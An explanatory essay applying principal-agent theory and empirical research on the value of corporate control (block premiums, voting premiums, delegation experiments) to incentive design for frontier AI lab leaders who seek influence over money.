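# Designing incentives for AI lab leaders whose main reward is influence rather than money

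## Why a leader's reward need not be money

When one person runs an organisation on behalf of others, those others need a way to make sure that person serves them. Economists have mostly looked to money to ease this problem, through the right mix of pay, bonuses and shares. But some leaders of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable AI systems, appear to value influence above further wealth. Influence here means power over decisions, together with the standing and effect on the world that come with it. Such leaders respond to incentives as much as anyone does, but the share price may not be the incentive that matters to them.

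Suppose the board of such a company wants to pause a profitable model for three months while researchers look into a dangerous behaviour. The company would lose a quarter's revenue from the model, but the chief executive, who owns no shares, would lose none of it. However, a rival is two months behind, and by the end of the pause it will have the best model on the market, along with the customers, recruits and government attention that the best model attracts. A board that checked only the chief executive's finances would miss this reason to oppose the pause. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has something close to this arrangement. Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* that Altman, its chief executive, has no direct equity in the company, only a very small exposure through an old investment. When an interviewer asked whether he did the job for power,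 he replied that this "would be closer to true".

### Whom a leader answers to

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes a contract under which one or more people, the principals, engage someone else, the agent, to do a job that involves making some decisions for them. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes make decisions the principals would not have wanted. The principals can spend money on monitoring, which Jensen and Meckling defined broadly to include pay policies, budget limits and operating rules. The agent can spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing not to harm the principals or to compensate them for any harm. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring, bonding and the residual loss that remains despite both.

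At an AI lab, monitoring might mean outside testers with access to unreleased models. Bonding is when a chief executive promises to stop training at a stated level of danger and arranges to lose something for breaking the promise. The residual loss is the harm from releases that the board would have stopped if it had known what the chief executive knew.

The agency problem does not depend on shareholders, so a lab with no owners can still have it. Jensen and Meckling saw the same problem in universities, cooperatives, unions and government bureaus. Fama and Jensen (1983) extended the analysis to nonprofits, which also separate the people who decide from the people who bear the risk.

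Most AI labs have principals other than their owners. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and a nonprofit governs it. So a lab's leader may answer to shareholders, to the trustees or nonprofit directors who look after its mission, and to a public that has no direct part in its decisions.

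These principals disagree because a risky release affects them differently. In an invented example, releasing a model now earns $2 billion more than releasing it after a pause, but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so if the company is worth $1 trillion, their expected loss is only $1 billion. They come out $1 billion ahead by releasing now, while society as a whole comes out about $8 billion behind. Those who look after the mission might side with the public, or they might think the company has to stay ahead to serve its purpose at all.

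Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, noted that Anthropic has told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the same filing contains little about the risks to everybody else, and called for a second prospectus to cover them. The complaint is a little unfair, since a prospectus exists to inform potential shareholders, but it does show that the law equips investors, as principals, much better than it equips the public.

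Having several principals also gives a leader more discretion, because almost any decision suits one of them. A leader can defend a fast release to the trustees as necessary to keep the lab funded, or a slow one to the investors as serving the mission.

### Profits and votes

Cash-flow rights are claims on an organisation's profits or sale value. Control rights are powers to decide, to veto, or to appoint and remove those who decide. In a company with one kind of share the two go together, but they can be separated. For example, a founder might have 5% of the profits and 51% of the votes. If a project the founder likes costs the company $100 million, the founder bears $5 million of the loss. The other owners bear $95 million and cannot outvote the founder.

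Jensen and Meckling analyzed a manager who starts as a firm's sole owner and then sells shares. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the firm's money on personal satisfaction loses a dollar. After the manager sells 5% of the firm, spending the same dollar costs the manager 95 cents. In general, a manager who keeps a fraction α of the shares loses α dollars for each dollar spent this way, and will keep spending until the last dollar brings satisfaction worth only α dollars. For a manager who keeps 5% of the shares, that is five cents. A manager with no shares loses nothing as a shareholder, so any limit on the spending has to come from something other than share ownership.

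Who bears the loss is less obvious. Say the firm is worth $10 billion under a sole owner's habits and $9 billion under the habits of a part-owner. Buyers who foresee the change will pay for their fraction of $9 billion and no more. The founder's cash from the sale plus the shares kept back then come to

(1 − α) × $9 billion + α × $9 billion = $9 billion,

so the founder absorbs the whole $1 billion. This is Jensen and Meckling's central result, and it is a comforting one for investors, because it gives founders a reason to accept monitoring in exchange for a better price. But it depends on buyers who judge the founder's future conduct correctly on average. And it protects only buyers. Members of the public who would suffer from a reckless release never bought anything, so they had no price to mark down in advance.

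The 1976 model fits AI labs badly in another way. Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict was probably that a manager with a small stake would not bother to look for profitable new ventures. There is little reason to fear this with a leader who wants influence, who may instead work extremely hard but at the wrong speed.

A leader's share of the votes can be much larger than their share of the profits. Dual-class shares, in which some shares carry more votes than others, usually serve to keep founders in control. Anthropic went further before its November 2026 share sale, which raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It created a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The seven co-founders hold it through a jointly owned company, and each could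 keep a say over that vote after giving away 98% of their shares (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all do so, they will have a claim on about 2% of the profits but still hold the deciding vote on most shareholder matters. That vote does not by itself give them control of the board, because a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the directors.

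Dual-class shares have not obviously hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points, while those with a single class underperformed similar stocks by 2.4 points. Among US dual-class companies, however, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2008) found that a wider gap between insiders' votes and their cash-flow rights was associated with higher chief executive pay and a greater likelihood of acquisitions that destroyed shareholder value. Both findings can be true, because founders who can demand extra votes probably have unusually attractive companies to sell, and a wider gap may still lead to worse decisions among those companies.

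### Private benefits of control

A person with many votes but a small share of the profits can still benefit from control. Jensen and Meckling listed "non-pecuniary" benefits of running a firm, including the office furnishings, the respect of employees, the choice of charitable contributions and "a larger than optimal computer to play with". Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's *One Share–One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control* (1988) distinguished the benefits that reach all holders of a company's securities from the private benefits that only those in control obtain. Private benefits of control are thus whatever the person in control of an organisation gains from it, in money or otherwise, that its other owners do not share.

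Some of these benefits are diverted money. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* gives the example of Russian oil companies whose insiders sold oil to firms they owned at below the market price. Auditors and courts at least know what to look for in such a case.

The benefits that make up influence leave no such record. One is the power to decide what the lab builds, whom it hires and when it releases its work. Another is standing, which includes rank among rivals and being heard by governments. A leader may also value knowing that he or she changed the course of a technology. *Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2004) estimates that control is worth 14% of a company's equity on average across 39 countries, though that figure combines diverted money with all the other benefits of control.

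A board can offer only some of these benefits as pay. In *Rethinking Private Benefits of Control* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), James An of Stanford Law School argues that some benefits can be separated from control and others cannot. A company can give a hired chief executive a private jet, a handsome office and even some fame, but it cannot give the same person safety from dismissal or unlimited discretion over strategy without giving up control. According to An, the social rewards of being known as the controller of a high-flying technology firm are also inseparable from control. If that is right, a board has little to offer an influence-seeking leader in exchange for authority, because authority is what the leader wants.

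An also asks whether people can share a benefit without using it up. Supporters jointly own Real Madrid and Barcelona, and one member's joy in a win takes nothing from another's. Thousands of employees can share pride in a lab's discoveries in the same way, but if one person has the final say on a release, no one else does.

Pacces (2009), in *Control Matters*, divides private benefits into diverted value, wasteful perquisites, and the satisfaction of building something whose worth investors do not yet see. He argues that this satisfaction costs shareholders nothing and rewards founders for effort that no contract could specify beforehand. He borrows the economist Frank Knight's picture of business as "the biggest and most fascinating game yet invented". On his account, the founder's pleasure conflicts with shareholders' interests only when someone who would run the company better is ready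 to take it over.

That is a serious defence of founder control, and it probably explains much of the appeal to investors, but it covers only the interests of shareholders. An points out that a controller can instead draw private benefits from the public, for example by threatening to move jobs out of a state until lawmakers cut the controller's personal taxes. Shareholders lose nothing, so they have no reason to object. Similarly, an AI leader who releases a model early to stay in first place may please investors and keep the rank while the risk falls largely on people who own no part of the company.

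### Influence as an end and as a means

A private benefit need not be selfish. Jensen and Meckling list charitable giving among such benefits because a manager may enjoy directing the firm's money to causes that the other owners did not choose. A leader may want influence for the pleasure of deciding and of being first, or as a means to a public end, such as bringing advanced AI into the world safely. A leader with the second motive may believe that this requires a careful developer at the front of the field.

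From outside, a leader anxious about rank looks much like one who sincerely thinks that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. Either would want extra votes and protection from removal, raise as much capital as possible and object to pausing while others carry on. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing as saying that it will slow down only together with the rest of the industry, a position either leader would take.

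The two motives lead to different actions only when the leader having less influence would better serve the public goal, for example because a capable successor is available or an outside body is better placed to judge a risk. Even then, a public-spirited leader can honestly believe that the successor is not good enough. Because this belief also justifies keeping influence, an observer cannot easily tell whether it is the leader's real reason for refusing to step aside or an excuse.

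Even colleagues who know a leader far better than any regulator does can struggle to tell what he wants. During early negotiations over OpenAI's structure, its co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. "Your stated reasons have changed," they wrote, and they asked how the title connected to his political goals. California Insider reported the message from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where Altman explained that he had been thinking about running for governor at the time. Changing reasons do not prove a hidden motive, since people often have several motives and rank them differently over time. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central fight as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. The jury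 ruled against Musk, but its verdict did not settle that question.

It is easier to work out what a leader would lose by complying with a rule than why the leader would mind losing it.

### What a safety constraint costs a leader

A safety constraint is a rule or commitment that makes a lab delay, limit or stop the development or release of a system because of risk. It costs shareholders mainly forgone profit. A leader who cares about influence loses time, rank and discretion, in amounts that depend on the constraint.

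A leader's time in charge is limited, so each month of delay means less of the work gets done under them, even if every lab in the world stops on the same day. Rank is relative, so a leader need not lose any in a pause that binds all rivals equally, but may lose a great deal if only their own lab pauses. A leader loses discretion as soon as somebody else can veto their decisions. Having to ask an outside evaluator before each release reduces it even if the evaluator always agrees at once.

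On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. On that reading, it is prepared to give up some discretion on its own, but not its rank among AI labs. A leader who wants influence as a means to other ends feels these losses too, because losing the lead looks like losing the chance to shape how AI develops.

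Giving up money is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman ruled out a stock market listing that year, citing work on safety. He has also said that the mission will come before the share price once OpenAI lists. Both statements may be sincere, but a leader with almost no shares loses little money directly when the share price is low. A low price would hurt such a leader if it made capital for computing power harder to raise, because the lab could then fall behind.

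## How the value of control is measured

Economists estimate what control is worth to the person who has it from market prices, because they cannot observe it directly. A controller who diverts money has to do it in ways that other shareholders cannot prove in court, and one who enjoys being in charge has no reason to put a price on it. A buyer often pays more per share for a controlling stake than the shares trade for on the stock exchange, and shares with more votes often cost more than shares with fewer. Both price differences may reflect what control is worth beyond a claim on profits.

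### The price of a controlling stake

Barclay and Holderness introduced the first method in 1989. They looked at private sales of controlling stakes in listed companies and compared the price per share with the market price just after the announcement. The difference is called the block premium. Both prices reflect the profits expected under the new controller, but only the buyer of the stake gets any private benefits of control, so the premium is an estimate of their value.

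The market price must be taken after the announcement because investors may expect the new controller to run the company better. Using the earlier price would make that expected improvement look like a private benefit, even though every shareholder gains from it.

To express private benefits as a fraction of the whole company's equity, economists multiply the premium by the size of the stake:

private benefits ÷ equity = α × (P_block − P_market) ÷ P_market,

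where α is the fraction of the company's shares in the stake. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, which trade at $100 after the announcement, and a buyer pays $130 a share for 40% of them. The block premium is 30%. The buyer has paid an extra $30 on 40 million shares, or $1.2 billion, which is 12% of the company's $10 billion equity. If a 20% stake had been enough for control, a buyer willing to pay the same $1.2 billion would have paid an extra $60 a share. The premium per share would have doubled, although control was worth no more.

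In January 1999, for example, the Ofer brothers bought 53% of Israel Corporation from the Eisenberg family at 508 shekels a share. The market price after the announcement was 363 shekels, so they paid a 40% premium for the block. Multiplying that premium by the 53% stake gives private benefits of about 21% of equity.

This calculation gives the right answer if the seller can make the buyer pay everything the stake is worth to the buyer. Otherwise the result depends on bargaining. Let λ be the seller's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. Let B_b and B_s be the private benefits that the buyer and the seller get from control, and Y_b and Y_s the value of all the company's shares under each of them. The method then produces

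λB_b + (1 − λ)B_s − α(1 − λ)(Y_b − Y_s).

The last term is an error, and it disappears if the seller has all the bargaining power or if the shares are worth the same under both controllers. In the example, suppose control is worth $1.2 billion to either side, but the company's shares were worth $9 billion under the seller. The stake is worth $4.8 billion to the seller (40% of $9 billion, plus $1.2 billion) and $5.2 billion to the buyer. At a price of $5.2 billion, the method gives the correct private benefits of $1.2 billion. At $4.8 billion, it gives $800 million, because the buyer keeps the whole gain from running the company better.

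### What 393 sales showed

Dyck and Zingales applied the method across countries in a study reprinted in *A Reader in International Corporate Finance* (Claessens and Laeven, 2006). They took deals from 1990 to 2000 in which a buyer acquired at least 10% of a listed company and raised its holding from below 20% to above 20%. They read news reports on each deal to check that control had changed hands, and dropped sales where the law tied the price of the stake to the market price. This left 393 sales in 39 countries.

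Their average is 14% of equity when each country has equal weight and 10% when each sale does. The country averages ranged from −4% in Japan to +65% in Brazil. Ten countries were above 25%, and fourteen, including the United States, were at 3% or below.

| Country | Sales | Mean value of control (% of equity) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 11 | 65 | 49 |
| Czech Republic | 6 | 58 | 35 |
| Italy | 8 | 37 | 16 |
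| Israel | 9 | 27 | 21 |
| Germany | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 7 | 5 |
| United States | 46 | 1 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Japan | 21 | −4 | −1 |

Many of these averages are shaky. Austria's 38% comes from only two sales, and Brazil's mean is inflated by one sale in which control was measured at 299% of equity. A negative value means the buyer paid less than the market price. This can happen because control also has drawbacks, such as having too much wealth in one company or taking the blame if it fails. In most of the Japanese sales, a company in financial distress issued new shares to the buyer, so the sellers' weak position may explain part of Japan's figure.

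Dyck and Zingales estimated λ at about 0.66, meaning sellers captured roughly two-thirds of the gains from a sale. Correcting for this raised the US average from 1.0% to 2.7% but hardly changed the ranking of countries. They also checked whether buyers were overpaying, in which case the buyers' share prices should have fallen when they announced the deals. Among 115 listed buyers, the average abnormal return was +0.5%, which is not statistically different from zero.

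In the same study, foreign buyers from countries with stronger shareholder rights paid less for control. Each point by which the buyer's country scored above the target's, on an index from zero to six, was associated with a premium lower by 2.7% of equity. That makes sense if buyers were paying for opportunities to divert money, since a buyer used to strict rules would find them harder to exploit. It is harder to explain if they were paying for the enjoyment of being in charge, which strict shareholder law at home has no obvious reason to reduce.

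### What goes with low private benefits

Dyck and Zingales also examined which national institutions are associated with a low value of control. In their 2002 working paper, which used a slightly larger sample of 412 sales, they tested each institution separately. A one-standard-deviation improvement in tax compliance was associated with a value of control 10.7 percentage points lower. The difference was 8.0 points for accounting standards, 6.8 for law enforcement, 5.8 for newspaper circulation, 5.5 for competition between firms and 3.8 for the legal rights of minority shareholders. It was not significant for the strength of employee protection or for the rate of violent crime, which they used as a rough sign of weak moral norms.

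It makes sense that tax comes first, because a tax authority, like minority shareholders, wants to know how much a company really earns, and it has stronger powers to find out. When insiders sell a company's oil cheaply to their own firms, as in the Russian case, its taxable profit and its dividends both fall. A small shareholder would rarely find this worth pursuing. Chicago Booth points out that a government may prosecute to deter others, even when the case costs more than it recovers.

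The press influences company directors through their reputations. Dyck and Zingales give the example of Robert Monks, a shareholder activist who badly lost a vote against the management of the retailer Sears. He then paid for a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal that named the company's directors and called them "non-performing assets". The directors were embarrassed enough to make all the changes he had proposed.

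When Dyck and Zingales put all the significant institutions into one regression, only newspaper circulation and tax compliance remained significant. They warned against reading much into this result, because they had few countries and those with good courts also tend to have honest taxpayers and many newspaper readers. Zingales was more confident when he spoke to Chicago Booth, calling a better corporate tax system the fastest road to financial development, but the data do not really support that much confidence about causes.

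Tax enforcement and newspaper coverage would probably affect the leader of an AI lab very differently. A tax inspector can stop a leader from selling the lab's computing time cheaply to a company he owns, but has no power over his rank among rivals. Newspapers can damage a leader's standing directly, but they can also raise it, and the cross-country data don't show whether coverage of AI would reward caution or speed.

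### The price of a vote

The second method needs no sale of control. The voting premium is the price gap between dual-class shares that have the same claim on profits but different numbers of votes:

voting premium = (P_high-vote − P_low-vote) ÷ P_low-vote.

If the high-vote share costs $105 and the low-vote share $100, the premium is 5%.

*What Determines the Value of Corporate Votes?* (Zingales, 1995) argues that a small investor, whose holding almost never decides a vote, pays the extra $5 for the chance that rivals will one day fight over the company and bid for votes. On this account, the price of a vote depends on how likely it is to decide such a contest and on the private benefits the winner would get. Simple proxies for these two factors explained up to 30% of the variation in the US premium across companies and over time.

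In a simplified version,

price gap = chance of a contest × extra payment per high-vote share if there is one.

Suppose low-vote shares trade at $100 and a contest for control would bring high-vote shareholders an extra $50 a share. If the chance of a contest is 10%, high-vote shares trade $5 higher, a premium of 5%. If a bidder appears and the chance jumps to 80%, the gap grows to $40 and the premium to 40%, although the private benefits of control have not changed. This explains why the US premium is small on average, since most companies are not about to face a fight for control in any given month, yet rises sharply when control is contested, as Zingales found.

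Lease, McConnell and Mikkelson estimated the US premium on voting shares at about 5% in 1983. This is the lowest estimate among the studies listed in *The Value of Voting Rights to Majority Shareholders* (Hauser and Lauterbach, 2000), which typically found premiums of 10% to 20%. The highest is 82%, which *The value of the voting right* (Zingales, 1994) found on the Milan Stock Exchange. Zingales argued that only enormous private benefits of control could explain such a premium, and a case study suggested that in Italy these benefits could easily exceed 60% of the value of the non-voting shares.

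A low voting premium can mean that control is worth little or that nobody expects it to change hands. A founder with 51% of the votes cannot lose a contest for control, so no bidder has a reason to pay other shareholders for their votes. Those votes may trade for almost nothing even if the founder would not give up control at any price. Dyck and Zingales note that the premium understates the value of control in this way when a company's ownership is concentrated.

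Tatiana Nenova made the widest comparison, using 1997 share prices for 661 dual-class companies in 18 countries. She used a model of control contests to convert the price gaps between share classes into a value for the votes in a controlling block. Her results correlate fairly well with those from block sales (0.59), but she put the value of control at 23% of equity in both Brazil and Australia, where Dyck and Zingales found 65% and 2%. Dyck and Zingales attribute the disagreement to selection, because founders are more likely to create two classes of share when control is valuable to them. Where few companies have two classes, those few are therefore unusual. Only 1% of listed companies in Australia had two traded classes, compared with 59% in Brazil. Differences of this kind accounted for 76% of the disagreement between the two sets of estimates.

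### What controllers accepted for their votes

Market prices show what small investors pay for votes. Hauser and Lauterbach found a way to measure what controlling shareholders would accept for giving them up. From 1990, Israeli regulators banned new issues of low-vote shares, and many companies then converted all their shares to one vote each. Hauser and Lauterbach studied 67 of these conversions. Holders of high-vote shares received extra shares as compensation in 35 of them and nothing in the other 32.

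The typical price for 1% of the votes was about 0.1% of the company's equity. At that rate, ten percentage points of the vote in a $10 billion company would cost $100 million. The price per vote was higher where the controlling group lost more votes. It was about 70% lower where institutions such as pension funds held a significant stake, probably because they bargained against generous compensation.

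Only two of the 67 controlling groups lost their majority, which may explain why these prices look low. A group that goes from 77% of the votes to 60% can still decide almost everything. The votes that would take it below half are likely to be much more expensive, but the Israeli data contain almost no such sales. A board that wants an AI lab's leader to accept a real possibility of being overruled should therefore expect to pay more than these prices.

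### A premium without private benefits

All of this assumes that people pay for votes because control brings private benefits. *The Voting Premium* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2026) shows that a premium can arise without them. Its model has one large investor with a minority stake and many small shareholders, who disagree about a proposal coming to a vote. There are no takeovers and no controlling shareholder.

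Suppose the large investor thinks the proposal would ruin the company and buys more shares before the vote. The shareholders most willing to sell are those who disagree with the investor most, because they expect the vote to go the wrong way and so think the shares are worth less. Each purchase adds a vote to the investor's side and takes one from the other. The voting premium is what the investor gains from one more vote, after allowing for how further buying drives up the price. An honest difference of opinion about the proposal is enough to create this premium, even if the investor diverts no money from the company and takes no pleasure in power.

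In this model the premium is also a poor measure of power. The large investor is most powerful once he has bought enough shares to become the median voter, whose view decides the outcome, but the premium then falls to zero because one more vote changes nothing. The premium can be negative if small shareholders dislike the proposal more than the investor does. His purchases then make the outcome better for them, so they hold out for a higher price and he buys less than he would have if the shares had no votes. Negative premiums had long puzzled economists, and Levit and colleagues found them for at least some companies in 27 of the 40 studies they reviewed.

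Their review also shows how much the estimates depend on the method. The averages below are percentages of the share price, so they are not comparable with Dyck and Zingales's 14% of equity.

| Method | What researchers compare | Average premium (%) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender offers for dual-class companies | A bidder's price for high-vote shares and the price of low-vote shares | 42.16 | 5 |
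| Dual-class shares | Market prices of high-vote and low-vote shares | 22.68 | 23 |
| Block trades | The price of a large stake and the market price | 20.27 | 6 |
| Record-day trading | Prices just before and after the date that fixes who may vote | 0.75 | 2 |
| Option replication | A share and a copy built from options, without a vote | 0.20 | 5 |
| Equity lending | The cost of borrowing shares in order to vote them | 0.02 | 3 |

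Part of the gap between the top three rows and the bottom three comes from the length of time they cover. A high-vote share carries its votes at every future meeting, whereas the last three methods value a year of voting or less. Buying a large stake also differs from buying one more vote, because an investor's first few votes may matter more than the last.

The older explanation still accounts for some of the premium. Levit and colleagues roughly estimate that high-vote shareholders could expect an extra 6.08% from takeovers, about a quarter of the 22.49% premium in the same group of studies. Their challenge also weakens the voting premium more than the block premium as a measure of the value of control, because a model with no controlling shareholder cannot show that buyers of controlling stakes get no private benefits for their money. *The Voting Premium of Stock* (2021), their CLS Blue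 Sky Blog summary of an earlier version of the paper, attributes the premium to influencing who exercises control rather than exercising it directly.

The model matters for AI labs because it implies that the price of voting shares does not show why an investor wants control. One investor might pay extra for votes to stop a dangerous release that they sincerely believe would destroy the company, while another might pay the same amount to be the one who decides.

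### Newer estimates

More recent work uses option prices, which let researchers track one company's voting premium from month to month. An investor who buys a call option, sells a put option and sets aside enough cash to pay the exercise price gets the same payoff as a share, apart from its dividends, but no vote. If the share costs $100.20 and this copy costs $100, the right to vote until the options expire is worth 20 cents.

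Yang, Ahmad and Radic's *Shareholder Litigation and Private Benefits of Control* uses this method to study derivative lawsuits, which shareholders bring on a company's behalf, usually against its directors or managers. The voting premium fell after such lawsuits. This alone would be weak evidence, since companies that get sued differ from those that do not. But between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states passed laws that made derivative lawsuits harder to bring, and the premium rose in those states. The states acted in different years, which makes it less likely that something else caused the change. If Levit and colleagues are right, the premium can change without a change in private benefits, but it at least moved in the direction one would expect if the threat of a lawsuit restrains the people in control.

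A third method works for private companies, whose shares have no market price. US courts often have to value minority stakes in these companies, usually to settle a tax bill, and they deduct something because the holder cannot control the company. The deduction averaged 16.72% across 106 valuations from court decisions between 1990 and 2021. At that rate, a share worth $100 to a controller is worth $83.28 to a minority holder, so the controller's share is worth 20.08% more. Researchers have proposed this premium as an estimate of private benefits.

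The estimate is close to the average for block trades, which is encouraging, but it comes from judges' opinions rather than prices buyers paid. It is even less suited to measuring influence, because minority shareholders ask for a discount to cover what the controller might take. If the controller merely enjoys running the company, minority shareholders lose nothing and have no reason to ask for a discount.

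### What the figures mean for an AI lab leader

A board cannot use these percentages to work out what an AI lab's chief executive would want in return for giving up authority. If the lab is worth $1 trillion, control of it would be worth $140 billion at the international average of 14%, or $10 billion at the US average of 1%.

One reason is that diverted money probably accounts for much of the 14% premium. Dyck and Zingales accept that some people value control for its own sake, but doubt that the pleasure of command can explain premiums of many millions of dollars. The differences between countries support their view. The premium is 65 times as large in Brazil as in the United States, and buyers' enjoyment of being in charge is unlikely to vary that much, so most of the gap presumably reflects how easily a controller can take money out of the company. The evidence on tax and shareholder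 rights is also mainly about money.

The figures also leave out any value that a buyer would not pay for, so they are least informative about the leaders who care most about influence. Suppose a founder would not give up control for less than $20 billion, because she built the company and believes in its work, but the most any outsider would pay for control is $2 billion. She does not sell, so the company does not appear in the data. If her heirs sell it years later, the data will show a value of $2 billion. Dyck and Zingales acknowledge that both of their methods have this bias, and that companies whose leaders get large non-monetary benefits are less likely to change hands and will have lower premiums when they do.

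Some leaders, such as Altman, have no controlling stake on which a buyer could pay a premium. Anthropic's Class F share has no claim on profits, so there is no matching low-vote share to compare it with. The block sales also took place in the 1990s, and none of those companies gave its controller influence comparable to that of leading a frontier AI lab.

A few conclusions do not depend on the exact numbers. In 284 of the 393 sales, the buyer paid more than the market price, so control is often worth something beyond a claim on profits. A leader with few shares may therefore still have a lot to lose from being overruled. A low premium is not good evidence that a leader would give up control for little in return, since it may only mean that nobody else would pay for what this leader enjoys. The value of control also seems to depend on outside checks as well as on the person who has it, though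 the evidence for this is strongest where the benefit is money.

Market prices cannot show how much a particular leader values control for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. If a founder turns down $20 billion, the data show only that no sale took place. Laboratory experiments can measure the taste for control itself more directly by fixing the money at stake.

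## Do people want control for its own sake?

Someone who refuses to hand over a decision may expect to decide better than anyone else would. To find out whether people also value control for its own sake, economists have to remove that expectation and see whether people still refuse. Several have tried this, mostly with students and small sums of money, and found that participants on average gave up some money to keep a decision, though many did not.

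### The price of a single decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired participants as principal and agent. Whoever had the right to decide chose a project and how much effort to put into it, and more effort made the project more likely to succeed. The principal started with this right and set the minimum effort she would require from the agent to give it up. The agent chose an effort level without knowing this minimum. If the agent's effort met the minimum, the agent decided; otherwise the principal did.

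The minimum she named could not change what the agent did, so it was in her interest to state it honestly. If she set it too high, she might keep a decision she would rather have handed over.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a principal who decides for herself has an even chance of 200 points or 100 points after paying for her effort. She will hand over the decision only if the agent's effort gives her at least a 75% chance of the 200 points. Later in the session she sees these two gambles again, but this time neither comes with anything to decide. For each one she states the smallest certain payment she would take instead, which economists call its certainty equivalent. If she cared only about money, she would value the two gambles equally, because her minimum was the point at which she did not mind who decided. Any difference is the value she puts on deciding:

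intrinsic value = certainty equivalent of delegating at her minimum − certainty equivalent of keeping the decision.

If she values the gambles at 175 and 150 points, she needs 25 extra points, or 16.7%, to make up for losing the decision. Bartling and colleagues found the same percentage on average, and a large majority of their participants put a positive value on deciding.

The method addresses two other reasons a principal might refuse to let the agent decide. Expecting the agent to be lazy was no reason to refuse, since the agent got to decide only after meeting her minimum. Dislike of risk would have affected her choices in both parts of the session. Mistakes are harder to rule out, because someone who named a high minimum out of habit, as people do when they haggle, would look like someone who valued control for its own sake.

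### Refusing a profitable handover

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports an experiment with 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich, who played a game in which principals could often earn more by giving up control to an agent. Each principal and agent saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one paid the principal 40 points, another paid the agent 40, and the rest paid nothing. Both players could spend effort to improve their chance of learning where the 40-point cards were. The player without authority then recommended a card, and the player with authority picked one.

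In two versions of the game, the agent's favourite card also paid the principal 35 points. Let E be the principal's chance of learning the cards and e the agent's. Her expected earnings were then

keeping authority: 10 + 30E + 25(1 − E)e − 25E²

delegating: 10 + 25e + 30(1 − e)E − 25E².

The last term is the cost of her effort. Delegating gave the agent more reason to search and let the principal search less, which outweighed the five points she lost when the agent picked his own card. A principal who wanted only money should therefore always have delegated in these two versions. In the other two, the agent's card paid her only 20 points, so she should have kept authority.

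| Principal's points from the agent's card | Agent's points from the principal's card | Predicted delegation (%) | Actual delegation (%) | Principal's average earnings, keeping | Principal's average earnings, delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0 | 16.3 | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 13.9 | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 100 | 35.5 | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100 | 42.7 | 18.4 | 26.6 |

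In the last version, principals who delegated earned about 45% more than those who did not, and the agents earned more too. Low expectations of the agents do not explain why some principals kept authority. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how much effort they expected, and calculated that with that effort, delegating would have earned them more in 92% of the cases where they kept authority in this version. Practice helped only a little. When 32 principals played a similar game 50 times, with a larger reward for delegating, they delegated in only 56.5% of the last 25 rounds.

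Much of principals' dislike of delegating seems to come from being overruled. A principal who had delegated got the same points from the agent's card whether or not she knew where her own was. Yet principals who knew, and saw the agent choose a different card, were less likely to delegate in the next round. Principals also delegated more often in a version where they could never learn the cards and so could not be overruled, even though delegating was less profitable there. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people want to avoid regret, because a principal who knows the better card can blame herself for giving away the power to choose it.

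If lab leaders react the same way, a veto will bother them most when they have already formed a strong view. A chief executive who has spent months preparing a release may resent a refusal much more than one who agreed to the test before the model existed.

Authority also affected how hard people worked. Players with authority searched more than their own earnings justified, while between 30% and 50% of those without it made no effort, although a little effort cost almost nothing. If a board moves release decisions to a committee, the chief executive may therefore lose interest in helping the committee decide well.

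### Betting on oneself

Neither experiment directly tested overconfidence, which is probably the most important rival explanation for leaders. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, measured it separately. The 108 participants chose between two bets. One paid $20 if they answered a particular quiz question correctly, and the other paid $20 if an anonymous partner answered a different question correctly. In the main version, before choosing, participants saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person answering it would get it right. Accurate estimates improved their chance of being paid.

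If participants had held accurate beliefs and had no interest in control, they would have bet on themselves half the time. Their own estimates justified doing so in 56.3% of choices, so they were somewhat overconfident. But they bet on themselves in 59.9%, and overconfidence cannot account for the remaining 3.6 points. The gap is larger in the published version (2014), where participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of choices and their beliefs justified doing so in 56.4%.

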